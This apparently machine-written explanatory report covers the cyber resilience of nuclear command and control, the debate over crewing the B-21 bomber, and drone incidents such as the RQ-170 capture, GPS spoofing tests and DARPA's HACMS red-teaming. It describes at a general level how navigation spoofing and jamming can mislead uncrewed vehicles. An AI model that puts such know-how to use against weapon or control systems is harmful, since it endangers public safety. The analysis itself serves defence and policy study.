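# Cyber resilience of nuclear command and control, with and without people aboard

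## How nuclear forces are controlled and how that control can be compromised

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders receive warning of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Engineers built much of it during the Cold War, when hostile software was hardly a concern. The Pentagon is now moving parts of it onto internet-like networks, and several armed forces are building uncrewed aircraft and undersea vehicles. An intruder who reached the computers or radio links behind a nuclear weapon might corrupt, block or imitate the signals that control it. Preventing that, or limiting the damage, depends partly on engineering and partly on whether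 people aboard the platform would catch problems that the technical safeguards miss.

Most public information about nuclear command and control concerns the United States, and even that is limited. In *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO’s Command, Control and Communication Systems*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, Afina, Inverarity and Unal (2020) warn that most open information on NATO's nuclear command dates from the Cold War and that officials have never verified some of it.

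### One order, from sensor to warhead

If another country fired missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the infrared glow of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track the missiles (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). Software already does part of this work, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the existing technology semi-automated. The assessment of whether an attack is under way uses both infrared and radar sensors, which work on different physical principles, so a fault in one kind should not be enough to raise the alarm. Time is short because an intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes.

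The warning goes to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the Global Operations Center at the Omaha, Nebraska, headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations. The president confers with senior advisers on a call. Only the president can order nuclear use, a rule that first appeared in an official paper in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. An aide who stays nearby carries a case with communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans. Officers on the call authenticate the president's choice by checking that it comes from the president and that nobody has altered it. They may advise against it, but the president does not need anyone's agreement.

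The Omaha centre can then send the coded order, called an emergency action message, to missile silos, bombers and submarines. It travels over a network that includes land lines, undersea cables, hardened satellites and aircraft. If an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground, the president can use the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, as a command post, while another aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines. The crews who receive the message authenticate it again, carry out the launch steps and release the weapon. Some weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), that prevents arming until the correct code is entered. The network must also carry any order to stop. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, quote General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who included "know when to stop" among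 the things NC3 provides.

According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia's network is as sprawling and old as the American one and also serves a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has less Cold War hardware. India and Pakistan give authority to councils under their prime ministers and keep their command hubs near the political centre, which leaves less infrastructure to defend but raises the concern that one failure could cut the whole chain of command.

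### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, which specialists call the always/never requirement. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) explains why these two goals conflict. A weapon kept ready for immediate use is more likely to be used by mistake. Disconnecting it from its control network and surrounding it with safeguards reduces that risk, but gives an enemy a better chance of destroying or disabling it before anyone can use it.

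The same conflict runs through cyber defence. A spare radio link helps a genuine order get through but also gives an intruder another way in. A receiver that rejects every message containing an error will stop many forgeries, but it will also reject a real order that jamming has garbled. Lindsay grants that digital technology can improve both halves of the requirement. It also creates more places to attack and more complicated ways to fail, some of which nobody will have foreseen. So when someone proposes a measure to make nuclear weapons safer, it is worth asking which half it helps and how much it weakens the other.

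### What carries the weapon, and who steers it

A launch platform is the aircraft, submarine, vehicle or silo system that releases a nuclear weapon. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that carries the warhead to its target and does not come back. The B-52 bomber is a launch platform, and its cruise missiles are delivery vehicles. Similarly, the Ohio-class submarine is the launch platform for Trident II missiles. American delivery vehicles have nobody aboard, so the argument about crews concerns launch platforms.

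Platforms such as bombers and submarines are also exposed to intruders for much longer than missiles in flight. A ballistic missile flies for about half an hour, whereas a bomber may carry its weapons for many hours and a submarine for months. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo, is hard to classify as a weapon or a platform because it travels for days.

A crewed platform carries its operators aboard, while a remotely piloted one has operators elsewhere who control it over a link. On an autonomous platform, onboard software is in control, without continuous human direction. A vehicle can switch between these modes. Remotely piloted aircraft, for example, are commonly programmed to take some action if they lose the link, such as circling or flying home, and they are autonomous while they do so. An attack on the link therefore does most harm to a remotely piloted vehicle, while an autonomous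 one depends more heavily on its software and sensor data.

A system has a "human in the loop" if a specified action cannot happen unless a person, who may be anywhere, takes a positive step. An uncrewed aircraft that cannot release its weapon without a code from headquarters therefore has a human in the loop. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but that promise does not require nuclear-armed aircraft to carry crews, which matters for the B-21 bomber.

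### Ways in

*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), also from Chatham House, lists thirteen areas that might be open to attack, including messages between command centres, weather data, and the laboratories and plants that produce the weapons. Some of these areas can be attacked by the same route, so there are fewer routes than areas.

Communication links are the obvious target. Unal and Lewis distinguish three kinds of interference with them: data manipulation alters genuine information, jamming stops a channel from working, and spoofing creates false information that the receiving system accepts as genuine. Sensors can be attacked in similar ways. Platforms and weapons get their position and the time from navigation satellites, and targeting data arrive from space and from ground stations. An attacker who can send a receiver a convincing false signal may not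 need to break into any computer.

Attackers can get into systems that have no outside connection through suppliers and maintenance equipment. A submarine at sea may be out of reach of the internet, but it contains many components supplied by contractors, and technicians attach digital equipment to test and repair it in port. Unal and Lewis consider this an opening for intrusion. They also point out that procurement contracts specify particular components and software, which may be obsolete or already compromised by the time the system enters service.

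Insiders have real credentials and know the routine. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a mad general sends loyal bomber crews to attack the Soviet Union. Lindsay describes him as essentially a hacker who targeted people.

Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. An intruder who meant only to disrupt a conventional campaign could therefore end up inside a nuclear system, or the United States could believe that the intruder was targeting one.

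The likelihood of such attacks is disputed. Unal and Lewis judged attempted attacks on nuclear weapons systems to be relatively likely, and increasingly so, from both states and non-state groups. Lindsay's view is compatible with theirs because it concerns success, which he stresses would be hard to achieve. An attacker would need long reconnaissance, tools made for the particular target, rehearsals, and a good idea of how people on the other side would react when their equipment malfunctioned. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare and affected only fuel production. Lindsay concludes that the likely attackers are other nuclear powers. He was writing in 2019, however, and Cortino and Murphy now include AI-enabled cyberattacks among the threats. If AI makes the preparation easier, more attackers could become capable of it.

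### What an intruder could bring about

A false order is a launch message from an impostor that the crew accepts as real. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's authority over the weapons, from NC3, the means of exercising it. An intruder cannot acquire that authority and so has to counterfeit the signals that express it. Authentication is meant to catch such counterfeits, and Lindsay thinks that a scenario of unauthorised launch depends on strong assumptions about how the intruder would get past it.

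Blocking a launch order is easier than forging one, because a jammer needs no codes. Blocking defeats the "always" half of the requirement, and it can also endanger the "never" half if leaders who are losing contact with their forces decide to launch while they still can. Lindsay doubts that such a launch would be rational, and worries more about a case in which both sides reason correctly from what they know and may still go to war. Suppose that one state has secretly disabled a rival's launch network. It expects to come out of a war well, so it presses its demands, but the rival refuses to give way because it believes its deterrent still works. The attacker cannot correct that belief, because the rival would then repair the network. Lindsay considers this the most dangerous of the twenty-one paths to escalation he catalogues.

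False information can mislead the people who decide into giving a genuine order, which will pass every test of its origin. Accidents have shown what this might look like. A training tape of a Soviet missile attack once ended up in live American warning computers. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American launch, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it up (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). Lindsay puts the number of false alarms at hundreds, if not thousands, none of which led to a launch, and leaves open whether this was due to luck or good organisation. False data can also enter further down the chain and send a properly authorised weapon to the wrong place.

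AI adds to this problem. Shanahan worries less about machines with launch authority than about AI in the surrounding intelligence systems, which could give leaders false confidence in assessments they do not know AI helped produce. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3. A year later, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), AI was being integrated into nuclear systems, but work on safeguards had not begun.

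The remaining effect is loss of the vehicle. The command structure stays intact, but the vehicle crashes, strays, falls into other hands or stops responding to its operators. Unal and Lewis raise the possibility that an intruder could destroy a submarine's industrial controls. If the vessel has no crew, nobody is there to notice that the instruments are wrong and take over by hand.

### Cyber resilience

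The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assumes that an intruder will get in and stay for a long time. Its *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Special Publication 800-160, volume 2; Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) defines cyber resilience as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks, compromises and other stresses that involve computer systems. In the table, the example for recovery is hypothetical and the others come from American law, practice or plans.

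| Verb | What it requires | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Informed preparation for trouble, including plans for bad components | US law demands a yearly assessment of the cyber resilience of NC3 |
| Withstand | Essential functions continue during an attack, even one that nobody has detected | Airborne command posts can take over from centres on the ground |
| Recover | Staff restore functions during or after the attack | A warning centre reloads corrupted software and checks the results against an unaffected sensor |
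| Adapt | Systems and procedures change as threats change | The Space Force plans to add missile-warning satellites in low and medium orbits |

Recovery may be the hardest of these for a nuclear force. Ross and colleagues say the main difficulty is deciding how far to trust a restored system, and add that an intruder may use the confusion to get back in. NC3 has to operate at all times, so it can't shut down for a weekend to check the restored system, as a company could.

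NIST's guidelines do not bind national security systems unless the responsible officials approve, so for NC3 they serve more as a vocabulary than as rules. Two of the guide's fourteen techniques, redundancy and diversity, are easy to confuse. Redundancy means having several protected copies of something important, while diversity means having different kinds so that one flaw cannot defeat them all. Three identical radios are redundant, but they share any flaw an intruder finds in one, so all three can fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Lindsay recommends both techniques but notes that spare systems cost money and burden the people who run them, and that dissimilar equipment is much harder to make work together.

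### Three jobs for a safeguard

A system can be resilient in NIST's sense and still deliver, promptly and intact, an order that nobody should have given. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, takes that possibility into account. His main concern is with armed forces in general, as autonomous machines replace soldiers and officers, and he looks to nuclear practice for safeguards worth copying. He sorts them by the job they do:

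- *Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Authentication and hardened links do this job.
- *Containment* means that one compromised part cannot take the rest with it. Designers limit how much of the force any single point can reach and avoid weaknesses that all parts share.
- *Soundness of command* means that someone checks the order itself, either because more than one party must agree to it or because people further down may refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

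Integrity of command protects against false orders, and soundness of command protects against false information, which can produce an authentic order that integrity checks would not catch. Containment keeps the loss of one vehicle from becoming the loss of a fleet. Blocked orders fit this scheme less well. All three jobs mainly serve the "never" half of the requirement, and only containment does much for the "always" half, by keeping a loss of communication on one link from spreading to others.

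Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which constrains them. The American rule on launch authority fits that expectation because no one else has to approve the president's order. Any check on the order's substance therefore depends on officers and crews who might question or refuse it.

In a human force, Torges argues, each person in the chain can query an order, delay it or refuse it if it is manifestly unlawful, so a corrupted order does not automatically reach everyone below. A machine that executes any authenticated order removes that check. The danger grows as fewer points control a decisive share of the force, which happens by default each time a machine replaces a person. Remote operators can refuse orders as well as pilots can, however, so this is a reason to keep people in the chain of command, but not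 by itself a reason to put them in the aircraft.

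## The B-21 bomber and the case for a crew aboard

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman is building to carry nuclear and conventional weapons. The US Air Force wants at least 100. It first released a weapon from a B-21 in a 2026 test (Singsit, 2026, *US Air Force B-21 Raider completes first weapons release test*). It expects to deliver the bomber to Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *B-21 Raiders set to be ‘on the ramp’ at Ellsworth Air Force*). The Pentagon also asked for a design that could fly with nobody aboard, which raised the question of whether a nuclear bomber needs a crew.

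### From "optionally manned" to two pilots

In 2015 the Pentagon's inspector general listed "capable of manned and unmanned operations" among the new bomber's requirements, according to The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* quotes nearly the same wording from the Air Force's fact sheet.

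The US Air Force already had doubts in 2014 about using uncrewed bombers for nuclear strike. *RPA Vector*, its 25-year plan for remotely piloted aircraft, said that such aircraft might one day include long-range bombers. But it said that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed" and that the Air Force might not consider drones for it even then. The plan did not specify the safeguards. It called for leaders to make the ethical and policy decisions soon, so that the technology would not develop without their direction.

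While the bomber was still being planned, Christopher Miller, a retired lieutenant general who had run the Air Force's strategic planning, argued that the pilots should be removed only if the aircraft could then do something it could not do with people aboard, such as supporting troops for longer than a crew could endure. He did not consider sparing the pilots danger reason enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits*.

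In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the service's bombers and land-based missiles, was planning on a crewed B-21. He said "I like the man in the loop", particularly for the nuclear mission (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). That same month Randall Walden, the official in charge of the programme, described the aircraft as crewed "with the option to do unmanned in the future" (Carr, *B-21*, an Air Force news report). By "man in the loop" Rand meant a man in the aircraft. But a human can be in the loop from anywhere, so to justify his preference, there must be something that only people aboard can do.

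By 2025 the Air Force was still deciding who would sit in the second seat. General Thomas Bussiere, who then held Rand's old post, recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who operates the sensors, weapons and electronic warfare equipment. In an August 2025 memo, he argued that the B-21 demands a wider mix of skills than flying alone. The War Zone took the proposal as a sign that the aircraft was already highly automated, since having only one pilot would otherwise be a safety concern on very long missions. The weapon systems officer would probably be trained to fly the bomber in an emergency.

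On 9 July 2026 the Air Force confirmed that the B-21 will have two pilots, overturning Bussiere's proposal (D'Urso 2026, *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider*). In its announcement, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, the service gives the aircraft's "mission profile" as its reason and offers selected weapon systems officers a route to becoming pilots, but does not mention hacking. Both plans put two people in the cockpit, so the decision is poor evidence of what the Air Force thinks about cyberattack. At most, it improves resilience as a side effect, because two fully trained pilots will be there to take over if the automation goes wrong.

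The announcement also leaves out the uncrewed option. The latest public comment on it seems to come from General Stephen Davis, who succeeded Bussiere in November 2025. Asked in his first interview in the post whether the B-21 would still be optionally manned, he called it "a future capability" and said that for now the command was planning for crews, according to The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command’s Top General*. The option therefore remains open, but has no public date. At least as of 2019, the United States had not specified whether the aircraft could ever fly uncrewed with nuclear weapons aboard, though Horowitz and colleagues thought it very unlikely.

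### What a person aboard can do

The security argument for a crew has come mostly from analysts outside the Air Force. Alexander Velez-Green opened *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, by arguing that people can and should automate many things, but not nuclear bombers. He was responding to unconfirmed reports that Russia was developing a nuclear bomber with an uncrewed version. Three years later he developed the argument with Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre.

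Horowitz and colleagues note that leaders launch a missile only after deciding to attack, but can send a bomber on patrol with live weapons while they are still deciding. If nobody is aboard, control of the bomber during those hours depends on its radio link and onboard software. Horowitz and colleagues say that leaders would in effect have delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to the link and software. That is a fair description of the aircraft, which would go wherever its link and software took it, but it goes too far if the weapons have coded locks, because an intruder in the autopilot would still lack the code.

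The obvious safeguards are encrypting the link and programming the aircraft to return home if the link fails. Horowitz and colleagues agree that both help but say they cannot always guarantee control, citing the American RQ-170 drone that came down in Iran in 2011. If an armed aircraft went astray in the same way, its owner could lose a nuclear weapon and face a diplomatic crisis. In the worst case, the other side might mistake the stray bomber for the start of an attack.

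An intruder makes the problem harder, and here the paper gives the reason that Rand's remark lacked, which is that a person aboard has physical access to the equipment. If a system starts to behave strangely, the crew can disable it or use a hardware-level cutout, such as a switch or circuit breaker that disconnects the equipment regardless of the software. A remote pilot can work only through the link and the onboard computers, which the intruder may control.

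A crew can also turn back on its own judgement, without a working radio or anyone's permission. An uncrewed bomber could follow a rule such as "go home if no valid order arrives by a certain time", which would often work just as well. But that rule would be software, which an intruder might have changed.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2018 that such intrusions are realistic. Its report, which Borja (2019) quotes, describes how testers took control of new American weapon systems with relatively simple tools and went largely undetected. This weakens the argument for a crew, since people can only pull a breaker if they know something is wrong.

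### Link or recall

Removing an uncrewed bomber's radio link prevents an intruder from reaching it by radio, but also prevents headquarters from calling it back. The aircraft is still vulnerable to someone who gets to it on the ground or plants malware in its maintenance software. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that full autonomy closes some routes of attack but eliminates the option of recall. The table extends their comparison to crewed aircraft.

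| Bomber | Routes for an intruder | What could turn it back |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed, with a link | Radio link, maintenance software, access on the ground | A recall message or a programmed rule |
| Uncrewed, no link | Maintenance software, access on the ground | A programmed rule |
| Crewed, with a link | Radio link, maintenance software, access on the ground | A recall message, a programmed rule or the crew's decision |
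| Crewed, out of contact | Maintenance software, access on the ground | A programmed rule or the crew's decision |

A crew therefore adds another way of turning back that does not depend on the link and depends less on the software, but it does not close any of the routes for a cyberattack. It also does not fully solve the recall problem, because a crew out of contact cannot learn that the president has reached a ceasefire. The plot of *Dr. Strangelove* depends on this problem. Major Kong's bomber cannot receive the recall because its radio is damaged, and he flies on resourcefully to his target. Lindsay counts the "indefatigable bomber pilot" among the film's examples of too much delegated authority. The crew's discretion is useful only if they use it to stop when in doubt, which depends on their training and orders.

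One compromise between a full link and none is a receiver that accepts only a recall message. An intruder who forged that message could send the bombers home but could not steer them, so the forgery would undermine the "always" half of the requirement but not the "never" half. Horowitz and colleagues mention another possibility in a footnote, a vehicle that takes cues from its surroundings instead of radio messages, but they note that an enemy could interfere with those cues too.

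### A war that a third party starts

The most alarming scenario in the paper is catalytic escalation, in which a third party hacks one state's weapon system and uses it to attack another state, causing the two to fight each other. Horowitz and colleagues present it as a worst case that is less likely than the other dangers.

To succeed, the third party would need to take control of an armed aircraft, which, by Lindsay's account of such operations, requires long reconnaissance and tools made for the target. To set off a nuclear explosion, it would also have to defeat any locks on the weapon. The victim would then have to blame the aircraft's owner and retaliate before learning that a third party had been in control.

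The locks may matter less than they seem, because the scheme could work without a detonation. In a tense crisis, a nuclear-armed bomber flying towards another country's border might be enough to make that country raise its alert or shoot. The bomber's owner would insist that somebody had hijacked it, but a state that had really ordered the flight might say the same. A crew makes the scheme much harder, since they would have to miss the wrong course or fail to correct it, and they could perhaps still radio the other side. But a third party might also try to start a war with false warning data, which would not involve a bomber.

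### The case for an uncrewed nuclear bomber

Adam Lowther, then at the Air Force Research Institute, argued in *Unmanned and nuclear* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009) that the Air Force should replace its nuclear bombers with a stealthy drone, based on the Navy's experimental X-47B, that would carry two nuclear bombs. He put the price at about $150 million each, compared with more than $1 billion for the crewed bomber the Air Force was then considering. The drone would need a much shorter runway than a B-52, so the Air Force could spread the fleet over more bases in a crisis, and it could fly into areas where radiation might overcome a pilot.

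Uncrewed bombers' most substantial advantage is endurance, and it meets Miller's test. Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 missions at 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80 and could stay up for several days with refuelling. They also cite a 64-day record, but a crewed Cessna 172 set it in 1958. Bombers in the air are harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on a runway. Leaders who know that part of their force is aloft have less reason to fear a first strike, so they have less reason to launch early on a doubtful warning.

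Unlike a pilot, a machine doesn't tire. On a B-2, one pilot can sleep on a small cot while the other flies, and Davis said the B-21 will have a similar arrangement. This makes long missions possible, but the pilots still aren't fresh at the end of them.

An uncrewed aircraft also has no crew who could be disloyal. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces to keep control with a few trusted people. But the remaining insiders, who write the software, maintain the aircraft and hold the codes, each gain influence over more of the force. Automation also removes people who might refuse an unlawful order, a loss that Torges warns about in armed forces generally.

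Lowther's comparison with missiles is harder to answer. Nuclear powers have trusted uncrewed missiles for decades, even though nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A drone can turn around before it releases its weapon, so it ought to be safer. The B-21 itself will carry a nuclear cruise missile that flies the last part of the journey alone. In Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*, Scharre replies that a drone, unlike a missile, might spend a crisis circling in a holding pattern, which would require very trustworthy software and reliable communications.

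The reply works for a drone on patrol, but not for one that stays on the ground, unarmed or locked, until the president has ordered an attack. Such a drone is a slow missile that can be recalled, and the case for a crew becomes much weaker. Some risk remains, because the flight takes hours instead of half an hour and recall needs a link, which a ballistic missile can do without. Lowther does not discuss hacking, but the recall advantage he claims depends on the link, and the long patrols that make drones attractive give an intruder more time.

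The balance also differs between countries. Scharre thought that the United States could keep pilots in its bombers as long as the aircraft could survive their missions, and that nobody in its defence community was promoting nuclear drones. He pointed out that North Korea, Pakistan and India are more vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues expect more generally that the less sure a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the more risk it will accept from automation. A Russian general said in 2012 that his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

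### How much a crew could override

The value of physical access depends on what the equipment allows the crew to do. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings. Without a mechanical backup, a pilot who distrusts those computers cannot switch them all off and keep flying. The crew can more easily do without a radio, a navigation aid or an automatic mission planner.

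A crew's power to override is therefore weakest over the basic control of the aircraft and strongest over the release of weapons, where a cutout only has to prevent the release. This helps with the "never" half of the requirement, since a crew can withhold a weapon even in a badly damaged bomber. It helps less with the "always" half, because a crew that has shut down half its systems may be safe from the intruder but unable to carry out a genuine order.

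Software can also fail on many crewed aircraft at once. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a fault struck eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line, and they lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. The cause was a bug, not an attack, but an intruder might want to produce the same kind of common-cause failure. Having a pilot in each cockpit did not prevent the failure, because all eight aircraft were running the same software.

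Pilots can also misuse the control they have. In 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 still had manual control but did not understand how the automation would respond, and the plane crashed, killing everyone aboard. In flight simulators, people using a very good but imperfect automatic system tended to miss problems it did not flag, and sometimes followed it even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger. Psychologists call this automation bias. People who rely on automation for long periods may also lose the skills they would need to take over.

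Automation bias also affects people who operate weapons. In 2003 American operators of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, even though a person had the final say over each shot. Their radar systems had given them wrong information and they believed it. A bomber crew would have much longer to think, but if an intruder could make false information look routine, the crew might never pull the breaker. Experiments can test whether pilots notice an attack in practice.

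If the Air Force ever installs the B-21's uncrewed option, the bomber will have software that can fly it without a pilot, and that software will presumably stay on the aircraft when a crew is aboard. The crew's safeguard would then depend on whether they could physically disconnect the software and still fly the aircraft. Davis would not discuss specific capabilities, some of which are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the design includes a way to do this.

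## Drones that were lost, deceived or hardened against attack

No country has acknowledged flying a nuclear-armed drone, so the evidence on uncrewed aircraft comes from conventional ones. Iran captured an American drone in 2011, and researchers deceived a different drone about its position in a test the next year. Defenders have since rebuilt the software of an uncrewed helicopter so that professional hackers who started with full control of its camera software could not disturb its flight.

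### The RQ-170

On 4 December 2011 Iran said it had shot down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, near its eastern border. Four days later Iranian television showed an almost intact airframe that closely resembled an RQ-170, according to the trade publication AIN (2011). NATO's force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance drone over the west of the country. Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* that the aircraft had been on a mission for the CIA.

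A more detailed Iranian account soon appeared in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer, who said he was working on the captured drone, claimed that Iranian specialists had cut its radio link and fed it false navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its computers placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He blamed the damage to its underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places. A former US Navy specialist in electronic warfare told the newspaper that diverting a drone this way was "certainly possible". American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous".

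The officials told reporters that electronic warfare was an unlikely cause because the drone was programmed to return to base if it lost its data link, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2011). This counts against the idea that jamming alone brought the drone down, but it does little to rebut the engineer's account, in which the drone did try to return to base but miscalculated its position.

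The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) raised the better objection that the RQ-170's lost-link procedure did not include an automatic landing at its home base. If that is right, false signals might explain how the drone got to the wrong place but not why it landed there. The American account also has a gap, because officials could not explain how a malfunctioning aircraft had come down nearly intact.

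The public record establishes that the operators lost control and that Iran got the aircraft largely intact, but not why. Horowitz and colleagues drew from the case the danger of losing a nuclear weapon, which exists whatever the cause.

### The test at White Sands

On 19 June 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys showed that false navigation signals could deceive a drone in flight. The Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target, a small civilian drone called a Hornet Mini, was using GPS to hover at about 60 feet. The researchers sent it counterfeit signals from a hilltop a kilometre away, and it wrongly registered that it was climbing, according to WIRED's *Drone Hijacking?* (2012). Their device cost about $1,000, but the software had taken four years to develop.

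The test made the Iranian account more believable without confirming it. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) pointed out that the drone was unprotected and the conditions were ideal. The drone also relied on civil GPS, whose signals are open, while military receivers can use encrypted ones. The Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had defeated the protected GPS on the RQ-170, but nobody has confirmed that. In testimony to Congress a month after the test, *Taking It to the House*, Humphreys (2012) applied its lesson to civil drones.

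The Hornet's own software worked as designed throughout, so a defence that only removes programming errors would have made no difference.

### What a drone does when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed vehicle is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operators. Designers have four basic choices, and each depends on the vehicle's ability to determine its position.

| Behaviour | Why designers might choose it | What can happen if the position is false |
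|---|---|---|
| Loiter | Operators get time to restore the link | The vehicle circles the wrong place, perhaps over a border, until fuel runs low |
| Return | The owner gets the vehicle back | It flies to somewhere that only appears to be its base |
| Continue | Jamming does not stop the mission | It carries out the mission in the wrong place and nobody can call it off |
| Land | The flight ends before the vehicle strays far | It comes down where somebody else can collect it |

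A designer can combine these responses, for example by making the vehicle loiter for ten minutes, then return, then land if fuel runs short. But the combination is less robust than it looks, because one false position can spoil every step. Three identical radios can have the same kind of common-cause failure.

The remedy is a second estimate of position that does not come from satellites. An inertial navigation system measures the vehicle's own accelerations and turns, so a false radio signal cannot alter its measurements. Its errors grow with time, however, and on a long flight they need correcting from an outside source. The vehicle can compare camera or radar images of the ground with a stored map, although this works badly over open sea. A crew can make similar comparisons if they think to doubt the display.

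For a nuclear-armed vehicle, each behaviour favours one half of the always/never requirement. "Continue" favours "always", since an enemy could otherwise stop an attack simply by jamming, but it means the vehicle cannot be recalled. The other three favour "never", but they leave a weapon aboard a vehicle whose calculated position may be wrong. A rule that keeps the weapon locked unless a valid order arrives is safer because it does not depend on navigation.

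Jamming in Ukraine has made these choices urgent for conventional forces. Both sides have turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and to onboard software that can keep following a target after the link drops. The owner of a link can also restrict it without hacking. In October 2026 Ukraine said that a SpaceX speed limit had slowed its drones, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.

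Moving control onto the drone protects it from jammers but creates the recall problem raised in the B-21 debate. To limit that problem, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute proposes a separate mechanism that the drone's AI cannot influence. It would hold each high-stakes action for a fixed time and abort it unless authorisation arrived. This suits the "never" half of the nuclear requirement. But an enemy could stop every weapon by blocking the authorisation, so a state that feared a disabling first strike might well refuse the mechanism.

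### Malware on the ground

The cockpit of a remotely piloted aircraft is in a building, where an intruder can attack it. In September 2011, malware turned up at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where pilots fly Predator and Reaper drones. It was on portable hard drives that staff used to move information between systems. The U.S. Air Force (2011) described the affected systems as stand-alone, but malware still reached them because people had to carry data to them.

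Early press reports said the malware was recording the pilots' keystrokes. The Air Force replied that it was a common program for stealing login credentials and that control of the aircraft "was never in question", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* (2011). No public evidence contradicts this account.

Accounts differ over who found the malware. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, reported that officials at Creech had known about it for two weeks without telling the 24th Air Force, which was responsible for defending the service's networks and learned of the infection from the press. The Air Force said in its release that the 24th found the malware and told Creech. If Shachtman was right, the technical detection worked, but the organisation failed to pass on the finding.

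The communications squadron at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, one of the bases for Minuteman nuclear missiles, used the Creech incident to warn about removable media. In *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011), the squadron recalled that the commander of US Strategic Command had suspended the use of memory sticks in 2008. Removable media were still a possible route for infection at Creech three years later.

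### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the most thorough public test of a defence for uncrewed aircraft as part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme's researchers worked on several vehicles. They developed their methods on a small quadcopter whose software was public, and Boeing then applied them to its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

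DARPA began by hiring a red team, professional hackers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team took over the quadcopter in flight and shut out the legitimate operator. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, it also got from the helicopter's general computer system into its flight controls, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

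#### Proof instead of testing

Testing a program on some inputs can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain, because no one can try every input. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and prove that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A computer checks each step of the proof.

Fisher and colleagues describe three proofs about the quadcopter's software. The researchers proved that it was memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. They also proved that it would discard every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any well-formed, authenticated message that reached the aircraft would eventually affect its motors.

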